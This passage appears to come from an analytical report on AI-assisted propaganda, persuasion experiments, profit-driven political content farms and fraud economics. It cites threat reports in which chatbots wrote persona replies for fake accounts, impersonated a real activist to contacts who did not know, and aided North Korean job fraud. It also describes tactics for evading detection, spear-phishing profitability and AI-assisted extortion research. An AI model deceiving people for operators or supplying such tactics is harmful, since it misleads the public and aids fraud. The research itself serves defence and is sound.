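The site used these articles mostly to look like a real news outlet, so that it could introduce invented stories about Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including some members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. AI may have helped by making the source look respectable, but Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as carefully crafted.

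### Elections and everyday campaigning

*Generative Propaganda*, the study that found Indian creators making their use of AI obvious, also covers what AI offers people who want to hide it. It is based on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. Few had seen deceptive fakes of candidates, but interviewees described how AI helped with avoiding detection, working in more languages and turning text into video.

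An Indian influencer explained that when many accounts post the same caption, observers recognise a paid campaign. ChatGPT can word each caption differently. In Taiwan, foreign propagandists had long exposed themselves through errors in converting mainland China's simplified characters into the traditional ones used locally, and AI helps them avoid such mistakes. The study interviewed no propagandists in Taiwan, so its findings there rely on people trying to catch them.

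These gains make low counts of AI propaganda less reassuring. Fact-checkers may miss 500 differently worded comments from one campaign because they look like the opinions of 500 people, whereas a fake speech by a president draws their attention. Meta found that AI accounted for less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation during the 2024 elections, but that figure would not include comments that nobody recognised as part of a campaign.

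Evidence from elections since then consists mainly of individual cases. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce Russian-language articles and spread false claims about President Maia Sandu. Anthropic found that one text exactly matched a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Versions of the same headlines appeared on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, and other pro-Kremlin sites republished them.

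The Malaysian operation was much more elaborate. It combined about 1,000 fake accounts with voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, but Anthropic found no evidence that real communities took up its content. The operators' software recorded millions of views and likes for a government official, but it was also built to generate fake views.

There seems to be no published count for the 2025 and 2026 elections comparable to those for 2024. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This is puzzling because the experiments have produced very strong results.

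### What the persuasion experiments found

Early experiments tested propaganda articles. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that articles by GPT-3 could be as persuasive as real foreign propaganda if a person improved the prompts or picked the best results. Newer studies test conversations with far better models.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, a conversation with AI moved participants about 13 points towards the position the AI argued for. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, four of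 them world champions, 8.3.

AI also raised more money than canvassers. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

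The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

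In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Depending on their instructions, models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, which is useful to propagandists. But telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Those the AI had argued out of a theory wrote noticeably better posts, while arguing for a theory had little effect on what people posted, so a false belief may not spread far beyond the person the AI talked to.

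In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that conversations with the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections.

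However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. AI's initial advantage could therefore matter in a conversation just before an election, but much less in one held months earlier.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most of these studies, people agreed to a conversation and then got one full of arguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each person a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot,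 and one of those groups ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

The covert chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a finer measure, which compares each shift with the normal spread of opinion, the open conversation was about 11 times as effective (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034).

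Covert persuasion may have worked poorly because people rarely talk to a chatbot about economic policy, or because a few passing remarks are easy to ignore. Either problem would also limit a real covert campaign. But the study covers only one policy, and a subject that users raise every day might give a chatbot more opportunities to persuade them.

### Why strong experiments and weak campaigns are compatible

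To be persuaded, a person must receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction, which comes from the political scientist John Zaller. Most experiments guarantee that people receive the message because researchers pay them to take part. The threat reports mostly describe campaigns that failed because their messages didn't reach people.

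Even a very persuasive chatbot can change few minds across a whole campaign. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 1% of them agree to a full conversation with its chatbot. If the conversation works as well as in Velez and colleagues' experiment, it will win over 2,100 of those 10,000 people. If the effect then fades as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 300 people, or 0.03% of those contacted, will still hold the new view some months later.

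The assumed 1% could be too high or too low. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who has run experiments on AI persuasion, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all a high bar. Attempts at persuasion can also put people off. In surveys for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), British and American respondents considered persuasive outreach less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. It also made British respondents less willing to take part, but the drop among Americans was not statistically significant.

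Most of the campaigns in the threat reports published short posts and articles, where an AI can't answer a reader's objections. A tweet also has no room for the dozens of factual claims an AI can make in conversation. AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write short, slow messages, so there is little reason to expect an AI-written tweet to be much more persuasive than a human one.

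Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that gaining real influence may be harder than persuading people in a study. The experiments are good evidence of what AI could do with willing listeners, but propagandists have rarely found such listeners in their campaigns.

### What would close the gap

A propagandist could close the gap by getting people into long conversations, as fraudsters already have. The Chinese dating studio's AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Those people wanted company, which is easier to offer than an argument about tariffs, but a political operator could also start by offering company and bring up politics later.

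At least one group has tried something similar. Anthropic found that people linked to the Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, had Claude impersonate a real activist on Telegram. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The impersonation let them reach people through someone those people already trusted. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, but note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. Nobody has reported whether the impersonation changed anyone's mind.

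Controlling a popular chatbot would be another way to reach people. If a chatbot had 20 million users in one country, shifting opinion among them by 1 percentage point would change the minds of 200,000 people, more than the margin in many elections. People who change their opinion on one policy don't necessarily change their vote, though. Few propagandists control such a chatbot, but a company that does, or a government that can give that company orders, would already have an audience.

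Researchers also lack data. They could measure the effects of real campaigns much better if platforms told them which users had seen a campaign's posts, because they could then compare those users' later opinions with those of similar people who hadn't. Captured records would also help if they covered the periods before and after an operation adopted AI, as DC Weekly's articles did.

### Violent extremists

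There is even less public evidence on violent extremists. Extremism is a small category in Marchal and colleagues' collection, and none of Anthropic's nine influence cases is about recruiting people for attacks.

Some individual attackers have used AI for practical help. After a bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, US prosecutors said that the bomber appeared to have researched explosives with an AI chat program. He might have found the same information elsewhere, so the case does not show that AI made him more capable. But an attacker does not need an audience, so the difficulties that defeat most propaganda campaigns do not protect against this kind of misuse.

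### The operations nobody finds

Every campaign described here was detected. A covert operation that succeeds completely will not appear in a threat report, so published cases probably make covert influence look less effective than it is.

Early detection adds to this bias. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and loses sight of it once the content leaves Claude. Anthropic banned the French network of about 70 fake news sites after the network had published at least 8,913 articles but before it could build a real audience. The network's low engagement up to that point doesn't show how large an audience it might have reached later.

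Some campaigns also do not need a large audience. The operation for Emirati officials created a front organisation by copying a real Swiss one, and wrote testimony that did not mention the United Arab Emirates for two people to give to the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic refers in its list of trends to ghost-written testimony at a live session of the council, but says in its account of this case that it could not confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. If a few diplomats did hear and believe it, the campaign might have achieved its purpose without being seen on social media.

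A campaign's effect is likely to go unnoticed only if it is small. If a campaign moved a national vote by ten points, opinion polls would probably show a sudden shift, even if nobody could explain it. A shift of half a point would be lost in ordinary polling error.

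## What happens when money and politics mix?

Some people produce political propaganda only because it pays, and others commit fraud on behalf of a government. Such cases are hard to sort by motive but easier to describe by asking who pays, who chooses the message, who profits and who is harmed. In a romance scam, the victim pays and is harmed, while the scammers choose the message and profit. In a mixed case, these may be four different groups, and perhaps only one of them cares about politics.

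### Political content made for money

The best-known case is from Veles, a Macedonian town of 45,000, where people published political news, often false, in 2016. They ran more than a hundred pro-Trump websites and earned money from ads placed through Google's AdSense and similar services. *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, by Hughes and Waismel-Manor, reports on nine interviews from May 2018, three of them with people who made such content. Those three said the work brought in about €1,000 a month, in a town where the average net wage was about $380.

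Hughes and Waismel-Manor also took an online course taught by Mirko Ceselkoski, a marketing specialist who had trained many of the producers. The course teaches students to pick a popular subject, copy the most successful pages and test which posts spread, and it barely mentions political disinformation. Ceselkoski said some students had tried advertisements against both Trump and Clinton, and the ones against Clinton spread further and earned more. The producers' choice of message therefore depended largely on what American readers clicked on.

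But some people in the business did care about politics. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), an investigation by a network of reporters who cover organised crime and corruption, traced the first of these sites to Trajche Arsov, a libertarian lawyer who admired the Republican senators Rand Paul and Ted Cruz. He worked with partisan American writers, one of whom wrote at least 670 articles for him. The reporters found nothing that connected the sites to Russia. Arsov said he had also tried liberal content, but could find only ten liberal Facebook groups for every hundred conservative ones. If so, money mattered a great deal to him, but he never had to choose between it and his politics because conservative stories suited both.

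The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a Muslim man in Pakistan who ran Facebook and Instagram accounts that attacked Muslims in Britain, often with AI-generated pictures and videos. One video, which showed Prime Minister Keir Starmer in Islamic dress, had about 400,000 views. The man said he earned about $1,500 a month from one Facebook page through Meta's payments to creators. He also said his English was too poor to understand the posts. The reporters doubted this because the pictures made the message fairly obvious, but either way, he evidently wasn't posting out of conviction.

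He had learned the business partly from online tutorials. In one, the presenter asks Google's Gemini for trending news, pastes its summary into a video editor that generates a clip, and uses ChatGPT to make the cover picture. Someone who follows these steps doesn't need an opinion about the news and may not even read it.

*Hate for profit* (2025), a report by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, describes a much larger business in Sri Lanka. ISD found 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups with a combined 1.6 million followers and members. Most of their content about migration to Britain was hostile, but some pages occasionally supported immigration. People behind the network also sold training on making money from political content. ISD concluded that the motive was commercial, but two politicians from Reform UK, a party that campaigns for much lower immigration, shared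 the network's content. AI helped the network produce posts quickly but wasn't essential to its reach. The network's most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, was about a real rally.

*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) linked a US network of YouTube channels that attacked Democratic politicians to Caleb Chan, a recent graduate whose companies specialise in making videos go viral. The presenters seemed to be ordinary citizens with strong opinions, but several were hired actors reading scripts that appeared to be at least partly AI-written. One casting notice offered $26 a video. The network had more than 45 million views. If YouTube paid $2 per thousand views, 13,000 views would cover an actor's fee.

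One actor told Tani he had got the work through a broker and didn't know who was paying him. Another presenter had criticised Trump on one channel and then Democrats on another, though Chan denies any connection to the second channel. Chan also said his company took no money from campaigns or other political clients. Before Tani's investigation, people close to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had privately speculated that a foreign power was behind such videos.

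### Political work done for a fee

A private Chinese company, probably working for provincial governments, ran a campaign that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon". Its staff asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts then posted them on X, alongside links to genuine news stories about power prices.

The same staff asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, the dissident also targeted by a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. The staff also posed as Chinese immigrants in America and encouraged a former Chinese police officer there to talk about the failures of US policy. A technology company has no obvious commercial reason to pursue all these subjects, but they make sense as work for a government.

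The provincial governments presumably paid and set the aims, while the company made the profit and its employees chose the wording. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, so it probably did little harm to American debate. OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it depends on new data centres. It had good evidence of deception because it could see the prompts, but that evidence doesn't show whether data centres raise electricity bills, which many real Americans also complain about.

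Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" contractor that served several political causes at once, running more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies in each account's invented persona and decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. The operator was trying to maintain long-term contact rather than go viral, and none of the content did. The messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm state involvement.

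Commercial operators also ran at least three of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. A French advertising agency owned the network of about 70 fake news sites. An Istanbul technology company sold the system behind the fake accounts in Malaysia. The Kenyan operator who ordered political tweets in batches of 50 used the same template to advertise shops.

Anthropic concludes that the French agency changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, partly because the agency rewrote the same news story with opposite slants for different audiences. But a content farm funded by advertising might also do this to attract readers on both sides, and Anthropic could not identify any client. The network's 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo are better evidence of a client, because they typically supported the Congolese government's position.

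### Job fraud that funds a state

Some fraud raises money for a government without spreading any political message. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies, which lets their government evade international sanctions. They used Claude to invent careers, write applications, prepare for interviews and then do the work. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job.

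The money comes from employers, some of whom are satisfied with the work. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that the schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes. At an average salary of $100,000, $300 million would pay for 3,000 full-time jobs. An employer may lose little if the work is good, although it has given someone with a false identity access to its systems. Honest applicants lose jobs, and the weapons could eventually do far greater harm to people with no connection to the company.

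AI may have let North Korea send out many more workers. They used to train for years at elite universities, whereas the workers Anthropic observed seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without help. But Anthropic sees only workers who use Claude, and skilled workers have less reason to ask it for basic help, so the typical North Korean worker may be more capable than the ones it observed.

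The workers' immediate aim is money, but the final aim is political, as with the fictional thief who robs a bank to fund a political campaign. Looking for propaganda would therefore not uncover this operation.

### Politicians' faces in investment scams

A scam can also look political even though its only purpose is theft. Suppose a gang makes a video in which a finance minister recommends a trading platform that doesn't exist. The gang picks the minister because people recognize the face and associate it with official authority. Its members may have no opinion of the minister. The gang profits from its victims, and a website that unknowingly sells it advertising space also earns money.

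A scam that impersonates a minister may harm the minister as well as the people it defrauds. Someone who loses their savings might blame the government, and someone who recognises the fake might be slower to believe a genuine announcement. These effects are plausible but much harder to measure than the stolen money.

Platforms can sometimes protect politicians from deepfakes without working out why someone made them. YouTube's "likeness protection" programme flags deepfakes of public figures. According to Semafor's *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, Newsom's office says it worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts that YouTube later removed through this programme. Many of them carried misleading stories about Newsom and California, so the total is weak evidence of how common investment scams are. But the same check could detect a deepfake of Newsom selling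 shares as well as one of him announcing an invented policy.

### Do mixed cases make the distinction useless?

One could argue that the distinction between profit and ideology should be dropped because so many cases are mixed. A page funded by advertising can spread the same hatred as one run by a committed activist. Hired firms do political work for profit, and North Korea's job fraud serves both purposes. Investigators who must choose a single label will often choose the wrong one.

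Operators can also change how they describe their motives. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reports that YouTube removed 20 channels after Tani's investigation. Chan then presented himself as an ideological figure who had exposed "hypocritical socialists". He may have been sincere, but if platforms were more lenient towards political activists than towards spammers, every spammer would have a reason to claim a political motive.

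This is a good argument against giving each operation a single label. It is a weaker argument against sorting the people involved by motive, because most operations include several roles with different motives. A client wants a political result, a contractor wants a fee, a worker usually wants wages, and a platform wants users and advertising revenue. Most countermeasures directly affect only one of these roles. For example, if Facebook stops paying a page's owner, the owner loses income, but a government that secretly pays the owner for propaganda is not directly affected.

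| Case | Client with a political aim | Who runs it | Who does the work | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Muslim accounts run from Pakistan | None known | The account owner | The same man, using AI | Meta's payments to creators |
| Chan's YouTube channels | None known | Chan's companies | Actors, scriptwriters and editors | Advertising on YouTube |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Provincial governments in China | A private technology company | The company's social media team | Presumably the client |
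| North Korean job fraud | The North Korean state | The North Korean state | Remote workers | Deceived employers |
| Investment scams with a politician's face | None | A criminal gang | The gang's staff, using AI | Victims |

### Where sorting by role works and where it fails

Sorting by role should work well for content funded by advertising, because someone who wants only money has no reason to continue once the payments stop. The Macedonian case partly supports this. Google expelled the Veles sites from AdSense, Facebook later removed many of their pages, and many of the sites closed. But Arsov blamed the loss of his Facebook pages, which would have stopped a committed activist too, so the case doesn't show that cutting off the money would have been enough. Some of the business also survived. A month after Facebook removed Arsov's pages in April 2018, one producer in Veles told Hughes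 that being identified would put his family's livelihood at risk.

Chan's business depends little on any one worker or channel. An actor who quits is easy to replace at $26 a video. Before YouTube removed the 20 channels, Chan had written on X that he lost 95% of his channels in January and that no single problem would bring the business down. Removing channels raises the costs of a business like this, but it may not stop the owner as long as new channels can earn money.

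A platform's incentives can conflict when it is responsible for cutting off payments to pages that also buy its advertisements. Under Meta's rules, inflammatory content about immigration may earn less or nothing, but ISD found that Meta enforced these rules poorly. ISD also found that 56 of the pages in the Sri Lankan network had bought advertisements from Meta.

The different motives of clients and contractors can help explain why hired propaganda campaigns continue when hardly anyone reads them. The client wants to change people's minds, but the contractor only needs to keep the client satisfied. In the Malaysian operation, Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. A contractor that can fake such figures can make money from a campaign that persuades nobody. The client may also know the views are fake and want them anyway, because they make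 a politician look popular.

Even so, stopping a contractor doesn't remove the client's political aim, and the client can hire someone else. Contractors also react differently to exposure. An advertising agency with ordinary customers could lose them if people learn that it runs fake news sites. A Chinese company that works for provincial governments may lose nothing when an American company exposes it, and its clients might even take the exposure as proof that it was doing its job. Both contractors want money, but predicting how they will respond requires knowing who their clients are.

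The North Korean case doesn't fit the scheme well because the workers may not be free to respond to ordinary incentives. A freelancer who keeps getting caught with a false CV might look for other work, but someone whose government assigned them the job probably has to apply again under another name. Employers can still refuse to hire anyone whose identity they can't confirm, whatever the motive. But sanctions enforcers need to know whether the wages go to North Korea, because an ordinary applicant who lies about a degree doesn't violate sanctions.

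Sorting investment scams by role clearly accounts for the money but leaves out the politician shown in the fake video, who has no part in the transaction. A bank that blocks the payment protects the investor's savings, but the video may stay online and keep damaging the politician's reputation.

Roles are least useful when one person has several motives or when nobody knows whether there is a client. Arsov owned his sites, chose their content and shared their politics, so calling him the owner does not separate his financial motive from his political one. Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror (2026) describes a BBC investigation into accounts that posted AI-generated videos of Britain under Islamic rule. Many of the accounts had switched from subjects such as US politics to immigration to increase engagement and income. Some also had links to Iran or the United Arab Emirates.

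An account's link to a country does not prove that its government is involved, since people there can also make money from Facebook or YouTube. But a government that wanted to influence British voters could buy an existing account and change its subject, and to outsiders this would look exactly like a spammer switching to a more profitable subject. A platform can remove fake accounts without knowing which explanation is right, but a foreign ministry has to find out whether a government was paying before it protests or imposes sanctions.

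## How does motive change the threat model?

An attacker who wants money has to make a profit, which rules out many attacks he could technically carry out. An attacker who wants to change a vote or expose an enemy can lose money for as long as someone funds him. Generative AI lowers costs for both, but it doesn't help them equally.

### When an attempt pays

On average, an attempt at fraud makes money if

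p × v × (1 − r) > c

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, v is the sum taken from a victim, r is the share of payments that banks or others block, and c is the cost of one attempt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scammer takes $1,000 from each victim and nobody blocks any payments. If an attempt costs 50 cents, he breaks even when 1 attempt in 2,000 succeeds. If AI cuts the cost to 1 cent, he needs only 1 success in 100,000. If banks then block half the payments, he needs 1 in 50,000, which is still far less than he needed before he had AI. To bring his break-even rate back to 1 in 2,000, banks would have to block 98% of the payments.

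In spear phishing, a fraudster researches someone and sends them a tailored message with a malicious link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, emailed 101 people recruited mainly around universities. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself and 54% for emails by human experts. An expert spent 30 minutes on each email, while the AI system needed about one minute of a person's time.

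The researchers then estimated profits, assuming that a successful theft brings in $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one. At a middle rate of 2.35%, a phisher in a country with average global wages who wrote expert emails himself would earn $1.20 an hour more than in an ordinary job. Using AI, he would earn $98 an hour more than in that job. Building the AI system would take about $16,000 worth of an engineer's time, which the phisher would recover after roughly 2,800 targets at the highest rate and 46,000 at the lowest.

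These profits are probably too high. Heiding and colleagues measured clicks but not thefts, and they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. Their volunteers had also agreed to receive what they thought were marketing emails. At US wages and the lowest success rate, even AI phishing paid less than a job. But AI takes one minute where an expert takes 30, so it would probably remain cheaper under most reasonable assumptions.

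Set-up costs also affect which victims are worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) points out that breaking into a program with 10,000 users is easier than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software. If AI can find simple flaws cheaply, obscure software becomes worth attacking too.

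AI might also raise v, the sum taken from each victim. Ordinary ransomware locks every victim's files and demands payment, because a criminal can't afford to study each victim. A language model can read the files and look for something the victim would pay to keep secret. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, a model found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee. It also found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, though processing the emails cost at least $60, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool.

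Anthropic disagrees, concluding in its September 2026 report that AI lowers attackers' costs but leaves their potential payoffs largely unchanged. It based that conclusion on real intrusions, whereas the Enron test was a demonstration. But at least one extortionist had already used Claude to work out how much to demand from each victim, so payoffs may soon change.

### Why scammers told unbelievable stories

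The break-even formula treats every attempt as equally expensive, but in a long scam the first message costs almost nothing and the conversation that follows costs a lot. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this difference to explain why scammers named a country that many people already associated with scams, when they were lying anyway and could just as easily have named another. In one online catalogue of scam emails offering a share of a hidden fortune, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

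Herley argues that the absurd story saves the scammer work. Someone who becomes suspicious after 20 emails has wasted the scammer's time and paid nothing. An unbelievable first email drives away nearly everyone who would eventually back out, so most of those who reply are unusually gullible. A more plausible email would attract more replies, including some from people who would eventually pay, but the time lost on the extra doubters would outweigh the money gained from the extra victims.

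Pursuing everyone in a group is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of the group who would pay in the end, C is the cost of pursuing one person and G is the net gain from someone who pays. Suppose a conversation takes $50 worth of labour and a victim yields $1,000. The scammer then needs about 1 person in 21 to pay. If AI reduces the cost of the conversation to 50 cents, he needs only about 1 in 2,000. (These numbers are invented too.) He can now afford to talk to doubters, so he has much less reason to scare them off with an absurd story.

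Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predicted this change in *LLMs and Phishing*, an April 2023 essay on Schneier on Security. They argued that the labour of persuading people who reply limits scams, and that chatbots would remove this limit. Many more people might fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for one posing as a prince.

The prediction has only partly come true. From interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds were still screening people carefully. Workers had to find out a target's age, job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and their team then decided whether to continue. This is consistent with Herley's argument for cases where conversation takes a lot of effort. The Chinese dating network that ran thousands of AI personas is closer to Schneier and Raghavan's prediction. It charged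 users for coins as they chatted, so it had little need to find out in advance who was rich or gullible.

Using AI to talk to victims may only move the screening to a later stage, because a scam compound's few senior specialists would still have to choose which victims to pursue. Collecting the money can also be a bottleneck. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that stolen bank passwords are worth little without "money mules", people who pass stolen money on before the bank can reverse the transfer. Criminals can use each mule only once or twice. That limit matters less when scam victims pay in cryptocurrency, because those payments are hard to reverse.

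### What an ideological actor gets for his money

An ideological actor tries to get the greatest effect his budget allows. The effect doesn't have to pay for itself, so he has no break-even point and stops when the money or the commitment runs out. For the same reason, Heiding and colleagues left espionage and ideological attacks out of their profit estimates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a propaganda campaign has $100,000 to spend. Getting one person's attention through advertising or purchased accounts costs $1, and writing the material costs another 10 cents per person. The campaign can reach about 91,000 people. If AI makes the writing free, the campaign can reach 100,000, only 10% more. If it instead halved the cost of attention, it could reach about 167,000.

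Cheaper text helps a romance-scam compound much more than it helps a propagandist. Most of the compound's staff write messages, so AI can cut much of its main expense, whereas writing is a small part of what a propagandist spends if they have to buy attention.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) provides some support for this. It found that political operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI to produce satire and other material, and had become better at building software for this work. But none of these attempts gave an influence campaign a breakthrough capability. A pro-Russian campaign called "Operation Overload" probably cloned the voices of real journalists and added the fake speech to their genuine news videos. This might make a false story more believable, but the campaign still had to get people to watch the videos.

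The example doesn't fit every political operator. Cheaper analysis and writing directly help those who conduct surveillance, which needs no audience, or who make propaganda for an audience they already have.

Political effects also depend on who is persuaded, and where. A scammer gains as much from $1,000 sent from Ohio as from Osaka, but a campaign to win a parliamentary seat gains nothing by persuading people who can't vote there. Swaying 2% of voters would change the result in a close race but not in a landslide. An ideological actor might therefore spend heavily on a few thousand people in one constituency, whereas a scammer has no reason to spend more on a victim than he expects to get back.

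### The two threat models compared

These differences lead to different predictions about how each attacker will behave. Documented cases support some of these predictions, while others follow only from the models.

| | Profit-seeker | Ideological actor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target choice | Anyone likely to pay more than they cost to pursue | People and organisations that matter to the cause, even if they have no money | Evidence |
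| Scale | As many targets as remain profitable | As many as the aim requires and the budget allows, sometimes only one | Mostly reasoning |
| Patience | Waits only if the expected payment justifies it | Waits as long as funding and commitment last, unless there is a deadline such as an election | Reasoning |
| Measure of success | Money received | Votes, policy, secrets or silence, though operators often report posts and views instead | Evidence |
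| Response to disruption | Changes target, method or business when profits fall | Rebuilds and returns to the same target | Mostly reasoning |
| Traces left | A route for payments, and victims who may complain | Often no payments from victims, and sometimes deliberate publicity | Evidence for fraud, a few cases for politics |
| Shape of harm | Many separate losses, mostly countable in money | Damage to groups or institutions, often hard to count | Evidence for fraud, mostly reasoning for politics |

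Profit-seekers should learn faster than ideologues because they can measure their success more easily. A scammer who tries two scripts can compare the takings within weeks and drop the worse one. A propagandist seldom gets such clear feedback and may spend years improving the wrong thing. This difference in learning speed is a prediction from the threat model, and researchers have not measured it.

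Profit-motivated and ideologically motivated attackers also fail at different points. Herley divides financial cybercrime into three tasks: choosing a target, breaking in, and turning the access into money. An attacker with another motive has often succeeded once he is in. Hackers who broke into the journalist Mat Honan's accounts erased several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account, but Herley thinks they would probably have failed to get any money. A defence that makes stolen access hard to sell would not have protected Honan's files.

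Mass attacks leave more traces than targeted ones. Anyone who contacts millions of people will alert security companies and rival criminals, who may copy the method. A single well-researched message to a minister's assistant might alert nobody. This difference depends on scale more than on motive, so a political campaign that floods a platform with posts is also easy to notice.

The row on disruption is the weakest. The Macedonian fake-news business shrank after Google and Facebook acted against it, but Caleb Chan said he could carry on after losing most of his YouTube channels. A profit-seeker will rebuild whenever rebuilding costs less than he expects to earn from it. AI makes new websites, accounts and software cheaper, so profit-seekers may increasingly rebuild after disruption, as committed activists do.

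### A test on cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a useful test of these predictions because spies, thieves and activists break into similar systems with similar tools. If they still behave differently, motive is a plausible reason.

Google reports that a group of criminals planned to exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password get past the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google is highly confident that AI helped to find the flaw and write the attack program, partly because the program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to attack many victims at once, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped them.

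Groups linked to China and North Korea used AI for similar research into software flaws. One asked Google's Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in router software. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. The methods overlap, so a defender who saw only the prompts might not know whether they came from a thief or a spy. North Korean hackers are even harder to classify because they may be spying or stealing money for the state.

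Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking operator whose methods match those of the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them connected to Ukraine, European defence or military drones. The operator stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. To reach particular people, the operator also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' connections.

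By contrast, a French-speaking criminal who probably belonged to the ShinyHunters network downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The choice of victims depended largely on which keys worked. Suspected members of the network broke into an airline, an energy company and a technology provider, among others. One also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was extorting, which would be hard to explain by a political motive.

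A third attacker, also French-speaking, worked alone and targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking. He then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected to a political movement. Anthropic does not mention any demand for money.

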